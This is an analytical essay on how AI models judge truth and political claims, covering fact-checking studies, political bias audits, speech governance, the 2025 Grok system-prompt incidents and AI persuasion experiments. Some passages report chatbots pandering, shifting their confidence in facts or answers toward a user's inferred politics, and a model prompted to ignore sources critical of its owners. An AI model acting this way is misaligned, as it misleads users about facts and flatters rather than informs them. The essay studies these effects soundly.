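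Asking ordinary people to judge accuracy is one way to rely less on the small profession of fact-checking. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Jennifer Allen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated only the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

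This result partly reflects disagreement among the three professional fact-checkers. The correlation between their ratings averaged 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three chose the same category for only about half the articles. Because Allen and colleagues scored the crowd against fact-checkers, they also could not have detected an error that both groups shared, such as a mistaken belief that scientists had ruled something out. X's Community Notes uses a related idea, in which volunteers write and rate corrections.

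AI systems now do much of this work too. Thibault Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, in *@Grok is this true?*, studied requests that people on X made to the Grok and Perplexity chatbots between February and September 2025. On 100 sampled posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, not far below the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Grok already did better when the researchers queried it directly instead of through its account on X. A developer could reasonably use such a system to search a list for doubtful entries. Using it to write the list is riskier, because a model trained on the same news coverage the fact-checkers read is a poor check on them.

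### What a few wrong entries can do

The immunization experiment by Raza and colleagues used 1,611 false claims. If 1% of the labels on a list that long were wrong, about 16 true or unsettled claims would be marked false. At 3%, there would be about 48. Both rates are hypothetical, but neither seems implausible for a list that includes political statements.

The harm from wrong entries depends less on their number than on how often people ask about them and how long the model keeps giving the wrong answer. Suppose one of the 16 concerns a subject in the news and draws 20,000 questions a day, while the other 15 draw 100 each. Suppose also that the model follows its training every time and that the developer notices the errors after 107 days, the length of Facebook's ban. The developer might then correct the answers within a day through the system prompt, or take another 90 days to retrain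 and release the model.

| | Questions per day | Wrong answers if corrected in 1 day | Wrong answers if corrected in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One much-discussed claim | 20,000 | 2,160,000 | 3,940,000 |
| Fifteen obscure claims together | 1,500 | 162,000 | 295,500 |

The single popular claim accounts for 93% of the wrong answers. A list with 48 wrong entries, all obscure, would produce 4,800 wrong answers a day, less than a quarter of what this list produces with 16. A developer with limited time should therefore recheck the entries people ask about most instead of checking the whole list evenly.

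According to company figures reported by Rosen, Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million posts in April 2020, based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles. Software found copies of the content the articles had checked, so each article led to more than 6,000 labels on average. Facebook could stop enforcing a rule the day it changed its mind, but a developer that has released an open model cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies will keep treating a claim as false for as long as anyone uses them, even if the developer no longer does.

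### Why the errors fall where they do

When a claim is new, fact-checkers have to rely on what a few experts will say that week. The studies of the Wuhan market, for example, came out a year after Facebook's ban. Public interest is also usually highest in those early weeks, so the judgments most likely to be wrong are often the ones people ask about most.

Political claims are hard to judge for different reasons, which time does not necessarily remove. People with the evidence may have reasons to withhold it, as China has done with the laboratory records. Officials may have reasons to claim more than they know. Even analysts acting in good faith can disagree about the same evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence largely attributed the agencies' disagreement to how they weighed intelligence reports against scientific papers and how they treated the gaps in each. Fact-checkers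 also look for claims that are spreading and politically important, so their archives contain many of the cases in which a verdict is hardest to get right.

People get hurt while developers wait for the evidence to come in. During the pandemic, Facebook removed posts saying that drinking bleach cures the virus. A chatbot that called this claim "unsettled" for a few months could have killed someone. Vaccinate Your Family's *VYF's Statement on the Vaccines and Autism CDC Webpage* calls false claims about autism dangerous at a time of growing measles and whooping cough outbreaks. A parent who skips a vaccine because a model sounded unsure has also been harmed by an error, but a count of wrongly rejected claims would not include it.

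The bleach claim was new in 2020, but doctors had long known what bleach does to people, so nobody needed to wait for research on COVID-19. When such evidence already exists, a developer can act on a new claim the day it appears. Claims about the origin of the virus were different because the evidence was new too, and a wrong answer either way was unlikely to send a user to hospital.

For claims of that second sort, "unsettled" is safer than "false", but some scientists object to that too. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), experts argue that false balance in reporting on the virus's origin has fed conspiracy theories. Their objection is fair if "unsettled" means giving two theories equal time when most of the published evidence supports one. But a model can say, as the WHO group did, that one origin is the best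 supported and that the question is inconclusive.

Fact-checkers have become more careful about this since 2021. When the *Daily Mail* announced in January 2025 that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", Science Feedback's *Did CIA conclude SARS-CoV-2 came from Chinese lab?* found that the headline misrepresented the CIA, which still considered both origins possible. It did not rate the laboratory theory itself false, so its verdict will stand wherever the virus came from. The headline's claim would also be a much safer entry on a training list than "COVID-19 is man-made", provided the compiler copies the whole claim and not just its subject.

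## Do models' truth judgments favour one political side?

A few mistakes in a list of falsehoods become a bigger political problem if they all disadvantage the same party. American conservatives have long complained that AI models wrongly treat their beliefs as false. Most tests find that models lean left on political questions, but few check whether the models were wrong. A model that takes the liberal side on the death penalty is expressing a value. It takes a different kind of test to catch a factual error, such as rejecting a true claim because conservatives tend to make it.

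### The viewpoint-diversity critique

According to the viewpoint-diversity critique, the curators, raters, rule-writers and experts behind a model's truth judgments come mostly from one educated, left-leaning part of society, so their mistakes about what is false tend to favour the same side. This can happen without bad faith, because people look harder for flaws in claims they dislike, and a busy rater may look up only the claims that sound wrong.

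Adding more raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of marking a certain true claim false. If three raters err independently, a majority of them will be wrong about 3% of the time. If they always err together, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, however many raters there are.

The worry extends to the research that raters and models rely on. *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024* (2026) used language models to classify about 600,000 abstracts and found that roughly 90% of the politically relevant ones leaned left. Every discipline's average was left of centre in every year. A model that follows published research on the test-score gap would reproduce any tilt in that research. The classifiers placed even the oldest abstracts on the American political spectrum of 2025. They may also have leanings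 of their own, though the study's checks with other data and methods gave similar results. A left-leaning finding can also be correct, and the study leaves open how much of the lean comes from the evidence and how much from researchers' choice of questions.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, on popular datasets for teaching truthfulness. These reward models tended to lean left. Existing open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

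This result could mean that the datasets reflect their compilers' politics, that left-leaning statements are more often accurate, or that they merely resemble the true examples in style. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a developer who tries only to teach truthfulness may also shift a model's politics.

### The trouble with questionnaires

Many early studies gave models a political quiz, often the Political Compass Test, in which people rate their agreement with a series of statements. Models usually discuss such statements instead of picking an option, so researchers forced them to choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced. The answers also changed with the method of forcing, with small changes in wording, and when the researchers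 asked for open-ended replies.

A model forced to respond to "Euthanasia should be legal" might tick "agree", but summarise the arguments on both sides when a user asks about it in conversation. The forced answer reveals something about the model, but most users will only see the summary.

Researchers later identified another flaw in quizzes. Models tend to adapt their answers to the person they seem to be talking to, a habit called sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that a political questionnaire strongly suggests that a researcher is asking, and that the model's answers partly reflect what it infers about that researcher.

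Later tests came closer to the way people ordinarily use models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four methods, including a comparison of models' wording with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined models topic by topic without asking them to play a persona.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces their summary. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly left. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw a left lean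 in nearly every model's answers on 18 of the questions. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them.

This design avoids the artificial choices of a quiz, and the result is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance because many Democrats agreed. But respondents rated how slanted the answers seemed, and people can see slant in a fact. A reader who believes that vaccines cause autism may well find a correct answer about vaccines partisan.

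Public opinion can also define neutrality. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choosing the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. An answer approved by 60% of both sides would beat one approved by 80% of one side and 40% of the other. This would work well for euthanasia, but for vaccines and autism it could reward an answer that makes a false claim look respectable. The method is proposed as a default for when no more specific knowledge is available, so somebody still has to decide when the knowledge is good enough to set the default aside.

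### The companies' own tests

OpenAI wrote five versions of each question in its October 2025 test of political bias, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to neutral to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the wording ranged from "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is "being invaded". The model GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

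OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and computer code, so the figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased. Even at that rate, up to 100,000 of every billion responses could show signs of bias.

Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics to test whether a model helps people on opposite political sides equally. In one pair, for example, one request was to argue for a Democratic health policy and the other was to argue for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers matched in depth, willingness and strength of evidence. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have affected the comparison.

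Anthropic used both a Claude model and GPT-5 to grade models for even-handedness, and the two graders gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.86. This agreement eases the apparent conflict of interest in having a Claude model grade Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

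Each test depends on prior truth judgments. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the grader must first decide whether they do. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, some prompts ask what research supports a position, and the grader looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides. If the research favours one side, a model can make its two answers match only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one.

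### Tests of 2026 models

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study to newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The *Post* limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The *Post* also asked each model every question five times. An AI classifier sorted those answers and agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases.

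The table shows the results listed in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* alongside the scores from Anthropic's test.

| Company | Even-handed pairs (Anthropic, November 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (*Washington Post*, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
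| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The four companies that appear in both columns rank in the same order, but the gaps between them are far wider in the second. The tests involve different tasks. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still take one side when a user asks it a plain question. Answering the plain question is closer to making a truth judgment, because nobody has told the model which side to argue.

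OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the paper's findings. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. The 30-word limit on answers probably inflated the figures, but it can't explain all of them, since Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit.

The paper's topics included the electoral college, taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and the death penalty. The parties' disagreements on these topics are mainly about values, so GPT-5.5's 80% mostly measures which policies its short answers favoured. The Decoder adds that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so presenting both sides is not always better. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer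 territory for resources.

A different test can give the opposite impression of a model's politics. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which Gemini showed a strong preference for progressive values, while Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. Gemini can show that preference in the study and still present both sides when someone asks about policy.

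All of these tests assume that a model gives everyone the same answers, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of 160 real users in five states, in the last days before the November midterms. Each user asked the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, which let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. With memory on, answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The results are preliminary, but they show that a single score can miss this effect, because equal shifts to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans cancel out in the average.

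Truth judgments can shift in the same way. In *AI Pandering*, researchers had AI programs pose as users with various politics and talk with chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots inferred it and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on it. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the view the user began with. The effect was strongest for extreme personas, so typical users probably see less of it. Still, a model trained to reject the vaccine claim may reject it less firmly for the people most inclined to believe it.

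Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits because models and their settings change every few months.

### Separating preference from integrity

A model may favour one side because it is biased or because the evidence supports that side. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock have proposed a way to tell these apart in their Manifund funding proposal, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. They measure two things. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how far a model favours certain views, institutions or people, whether or not the facts support it. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well it handles evidence, which covers testing hypotheses impartially, describing other perspectives precisely, recalling facts and making forecasts with suitable confidence.

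They combine the two into a measure of ideological bias (IB):

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose a model has a viewpoint preference of 0.6. If its epistemic integrity is 0.9, its bias is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If its integrity is only 0.5, the same preference gives a bias of 0.30. With perfect integrity, the bias is zero however strong the preference, because such a model is assumed to prefer a view only because the evidence supports it.

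That reasoning suits factual claims better than values. A model could recall every fact about the death penalty correctly, forecast its effects well and still argue for abolition every time. The formula would give it a bias of zero, although no evidence settles whether the state should execute murderers. Because the integrity score is an average, a model could also score highly by doing well on history and economics while handling a few contested political claims badly. The formula would then discount its slant on those claims, even though the slant there was unjustified.

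The separate measures are more useful than the formula, especially what Rozado and Tetlock call turnabout tests. A tester gives a model the same material twice and changes only the political cue. If the model finds a flaw in a study when the result favours conservatives but misses it when the result favours liberals, it has applied a double standard, and the tester can detect this without knowing whether the result is true.

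Rozado reported results for thirty models in a 2026 update on the same page. Some tasks linked material such as a mathematical proof, a piece of code or a CV to a left-leaning or right-leaning person. On these, the models tilted only modestly to the left on average, and more capable models tilted less. Other tasks asked models to assess politically framed evidence, such as research designs, news articles and data on whether a policy worked. The tilt was larger on these tasks and did not shrink as models became more capable. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues only partly reduced the tilt.

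These results are the strongest support so far for the viewpoint-diversity critique, because they concern standards of evidence rather than opinions. One serious objection is that some of the larger tilt may reflect reasonable expectations. An author's politics are irrelevant to a proof, but a news article's source can be a fair reason to trust it more or less, and anyone with good evidence that a policy fails should be more suspicious of a study that finds it works. A critic can answer that the model learned its expectations from the same slanted literature. Rozado and Tetlock plan to give people the same tasks, which would show whether models are any less consistent than the humans who would otherwise do the judging.

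Developers could train models for this kind of consistency as well as test for it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) proposes training models to treat matching topics from opposing political sides the same way.

### Why an accurate model can look slanted

A model that applied one standard to everybody would still reject more of one party's claims if that party's supporters spread more false ones. The best evidence that this can happen comes from social media. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend the Trump supporters as the Biden supporters, but the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so the difference in suspensions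 does not by itself show discrimination.

Mosleh and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because liberal experts had decided which sites were low-quality. They also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from groups made up only of Republicans, and the difference remained with both. Data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023 showed similar patterns.

This doesn't prove that Twitter enforced its rules fairly. A company could suspend one side more often both because that side shares more bad links and because moderators dislike it. According to MIT Sloan's release on the study (2024), unequal sanctions are not in themselves evidence of biased policies. The ratings also applied to whole news sites, so they cannot show that any particular claim was false.

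Single posts show a similar pattern. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined X's Community Notes, which appear only when users with different views agree on them. Notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 corrected Republicans about twice as often as Democrats, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. This count has the same weakness as tallies of fact-checkers' verdicts, because volunteers choose which posts to check. But the result is harder to blame on the politics of a single profession.

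An invented example shows how such a difference affects a slant score. Users put 20 claims to a model, 10 popular with Party A and 10 with Party B. Seven of Party A's claims and three of Party B's are false. The table compares three models.

| Model | Party A's claims rejected | Party B's claims rejected | Gap | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
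| Tilted | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The accurate model rejects exactly the ten false claims, so Party A's supporters see it reject more than twice as many of their claims as of Party B's. The balanced model has no gap, but only because it accepts two of Party A's false claims and rejects two of Party B's true ones. The tilted model makes two mistakes to the balanced model's four, but both hurt Party A, since it rejects one of Party A's true claims and accepts one of Party B's false ones. Party A has a real grievance against the tilted model. Counting the mistakes on each party's claims separately would distinguish that grievance from its complaint about the accurate model, but the gap alone would not.

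Counting a model's mistakes requires knowing which claims are false, and the critics dispute that. Suppose the fact-checkers were wrong about the four claims on which the accurate and balanced models differ. Then each party has five false claims, the "balanced" model has made no mistakes, and the "accurate" model has made four, all against Party A. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* describes this circularity. To know that the entries on a list are misinformation, a developer must know that the process for choosing them was reliable, but to know that, the developer must already know that the entries are misinformation.

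This circularity is a bigger problem for some claims than others. Forecasts avoid it because events eventually prove them right or wrong, whatever fact-checkers thought. Turnabout tests avoid it by comparing a model with itself. And when a group of Republicans rates a site popular with Republicans as untrustworthy, liberal bias is an unlikely explanation.

### What slant reveals about legitimacy

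OpenAI says that ChatGPT is objective by default. If most of its short answers on disputed policies take one side, users can fairly ask the company to explain, without first settling who is right about a policy such as the death penalty. A slant score is good evidence for a complaint that a company has fallen short of a standard it announced. Auditors can also use the score to choose which topics to examine for double standards.

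A score near zero is weak evidence that a model's judgments are legitimate, because a company could reach it by training the model to accept some of one party's falsehoods, as the balanced model in the example does. A large gap does not make the judgments illegitimate if the company can show the evidence behind each one and would apply the same standard to the other side.

The viewpoint-diversity critique includes an objection to procedure that applies even if every answer is accurate. People who learn that nobody with their outlook helped to write the rules, rate the answers or compile the list have less reason to trust verdicts they cannot check, and most people cannot check most verdicts. This objection is stronger on some questions than on others. A panel on the shape of the Earth doesn't need a member who thinks it is flat, and a panel on vaccines needs epidemiologists far more than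 it needs party balance. But if the members of a panel on why average test scores differ all vote the same way, they could easily overlook an explanation that their opponents would have raised.

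## Is this centralised speech governance?

Suppose a company removed every double standard from its model and hired raters from across the political spectrum. A critic could still object that no company should decide what is false for hundreds of millions of people. Critics often call this censorship. A more careful version of the charge calls it centralised speech governance, and it rests on five premises:

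1. A few firms decide what widely used models treat as false.
2. They decide by general rules.
3. The rules reach a very large number of people.
4. Users cannot easily see the rules or avoid them.
5. The rules affect what people come to believe.

If all five are true, a few companies hold a power over public belief that most people would distrust in a government.

### What it means to govern speech

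Lawyers traditionally treated free speech as a matter between the government and the speaker. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) added private companies as a third party. These companies own the infrastructure that people speak through, including social media platforms, search engines and payment systems, and they also set rules for speakers. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) examined the people, rules and processes behind platforms' decisions about speech. Facebook and its competitors had written detailed rules about what users could post, and American law left them largely free to set those rules as they chose.

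Private speech governance means that a private body makes and enforces general rules about what may be said, shown or affirmed. Facebook did this when it banned all posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, whereas an editor who turns down one article decides only about that article. Balkin (2023) argued in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* that private rules have become more central to the practice of free speech, and First Amendment law less so.

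AI companies also make general rules and enforce them through training. But Klonick and Balkin were writing about companies that control what other people say. A company that trains its model to reject the vaccine claim controls the output of its own product, without removing anyone's post. The rule affects other people less directly. The model may leave authors' work out of its answers, users who write with its help may get a different draft, and users who ask a question get the company's judgment as the answer. This is speech governance only if the term covers what a company's model states as true as well as what the company lets other people say.

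### How a model compares with older gatekeepers

| | Whose speech it affects | Can users see what is missing? | Alternatives | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State censor | Everyone under the state's control | Usually not | Few legal ones | Sometimes the speaker, in court |
| Platform moderator | People who post | Sometimes, from a label or notice | Other platforms, though followers may not move | Usually the person who posted |
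| Newspaper | Its writers and people seeking coverage | Not from the paper itself | Many | Readers can request corrections, and people it defames can sue |
| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | Yes, in each page's public history | Other reference works and the cited sources | Anyone willing to join the discussion |
| Search engine | Website owners | Partly, since lower results stay visible | Other search engines | Site owners, in some cases |
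| AI model | The company's own output, and indirectly authors and users | Rarely | Other models, search engines and books | Users can send feedback, but usually get no ruling |

An AI company has far less power over speakers than a censor, who can punish people for publishing anywhere, and less than a moderator, who can remove a post. But someone whose post is removed often knows about it and has a reason to complain. When a model tells a user that someone else's claim is false, the person who made the claim usually never finds out.

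An encyclopedia is the closest comparison to a chatbot, because both state facts in their own voice to people who mostly trust them. But everyone who opens a Wikipedia page sees the same text and can look up what editors removed and why. A chatbot answers each user privately in slightly different words, so journalists and rivals have no common text to criticise. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, at least has public pages. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 of its articles with Wikipedia's and found that Grokipedia's were longer but had fewer references per word, which gives readers less to check the text against.

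Newspapers also leave out a great deal, but regular readers usually know a paper's politics and may have chosen it for that reason. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as objective by default, so its users have less warning of any slant.

### How few firms, and how similar are their models?

The chatbot market is concentrated. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb of visits to the seven largest general chatbots. In October 2026, ChatGPT received 56.6% of these visits, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% and the other four a combined 7%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The chatbot shares give a score of about 3,970, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The score was about 5,580 a year earlier,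 so the market is becoming less concentrated.

The shares depend on what one counts. Momentic's figures leave out Meta's assistant, which they don't list as a separate website, and Chinese assistants such as Doubao. Fortune (2026) reported app data from early in the year in which Grok had 15.2% of the market, while its share of web visits in January was 3.5%. ChatGPT and Gemini came first and second on both measures.

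They also reach a great many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly active users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Far fewer people encounter any particular truth judgment, since most users are not asking about, for example, the origin of COVID-19.

The companies' published rules are general, as the second premise requires, although businesses can override many of them and chatbots may sound less certain with some users than with others. Being general is part of what makes the rules a form of governance, but it isn't a fault, because people can criticise published rules, which they couldn't do with a private order to change one answer.

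A market with many firms could still be centralised in effect if their models all gave the same answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines questions that two models both got wrong and reports substantial agreement on the same wrong answer. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models were more alike in their errors. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

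*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of 15 models. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Checking a doubtful answer with a second chatbot may therefore give users less protection than it seems.

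These were exam questions with known answers. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares models on claims closer to contested ones, using Perplexity to judge 600 posts on X that users had asked Grok to check. Among the posts that Perplexity could resolve, it confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. In some of those cases, the models agreed because both were right. But Perplexity also reached a definite judgment on 167 posts that Grok had called mixed, and found 100 of them accurate. Models that usually agree when both give a definite verdict can therefore still disagree about whether a claim is clear enough for one.

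The best-known claim that different AI models give similar responses concerns creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and found that responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. The figure compares numerical summaries of meaning, so it doesn't mean that 71% of the words or ideas matched. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that this measure is high whenever two texts respond to the same request. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the 80% mark that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained, but it would take a comparison with human writers to show how much of it is peculiar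 to AI.

The *Washington Post*'s test showed that different companies' models differ a great deal on disputed policies. The danger that they will all give the same verdict therefore seems greater for factual mistakes than for political opinions, though a claim such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19 could belong to either category.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is a chatbot and an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who tag it. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that when another user asked about these replies, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to address the topic.

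Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, but xAI confirmed that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to direct a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its statement that the change had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not disclose what had happened to the staff responsible.

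The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when users found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, of spreading misinformation. That line was a clear truth judgment because it settled a disputed question by excluding the evidence for one side.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed that instruction on July 8. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI later apologised and blamed an update, live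 for about 16 hours, that had made Grok prone to echoing extremist posts on X.

These incidents show how quickly one company, or one employee, can change a model's answers for everyone. Many people affected had not chosen to use Grok, but saw its replies under other people's posts. Hall's comment also suggests that the company has less control than it might like, since a single sentence in a prompt can have unintended effects.

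Users noticed the May change within hours, but only because the replies were public and absurd. If the instruction had told Grok to call one disputed claim "unsettled", users might have taken much longer to notice, especially in private conversations. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice such changes. In July, they could read the directive and see xAI delete it. But they can't learn from a published prompt what judgments a company has built in through post-training.

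### Do the answers change what people believe?

Two sets of British experiments provide the best evidence on what a model can do when told to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Post-training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and the best prompt increased it by 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The two effective methods, post-training and prompting, are also the ones companies use to build truth judgments into models.

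The most persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling another model to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive.

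*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The models moved opinion by about 14 points relative to a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, moved it by 8.3 points. The models' advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers held the models to human speed and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

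Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey. It might not have time to fade in people who use chatbots every week, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models. They also warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Users' difficulty in spotting false claims makes the companies' power look dangerous, but it also gives the companies a good reason to make truth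 judgments.

Few people ask a chatbot to persuade them, and the participants were paid to stay in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A plain factual question is a better test of ordinary use. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had people read about historical events in either AI summaries or Wikipedia entries. Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe* reports that, in a sample of 1,912 people, GPT-4o's default summaries, which it had not been asked to make persuasive, moved readers towards more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) calls the effects modest but notes that they could compound. Wikipedia has its own slant, so the comparison cannot show which text was closer to neutral.

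*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Warning some of them that its training data favoured the opposing party made ChatGPT less persuasive. This suggests that users could protect themselves from a biased model if they knew about the bias. But ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists, so the warning also helped people hold on to misconceptions.

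### The companies' defence

Defenders of the companies can reply that everyone remains free to speak. Facebook removed people's posts when it banned the "man-made" claim, but a model that calls the same claim false doesn't remove any post, book or website. A user who believes in the laboratory origin can still ask the model for help arguing for it. This answers the charge of censorship well but the charge of governance less completely, because speakers also need an audience, and more of that audience now gets a summary from a chatbot instead of reading the original.

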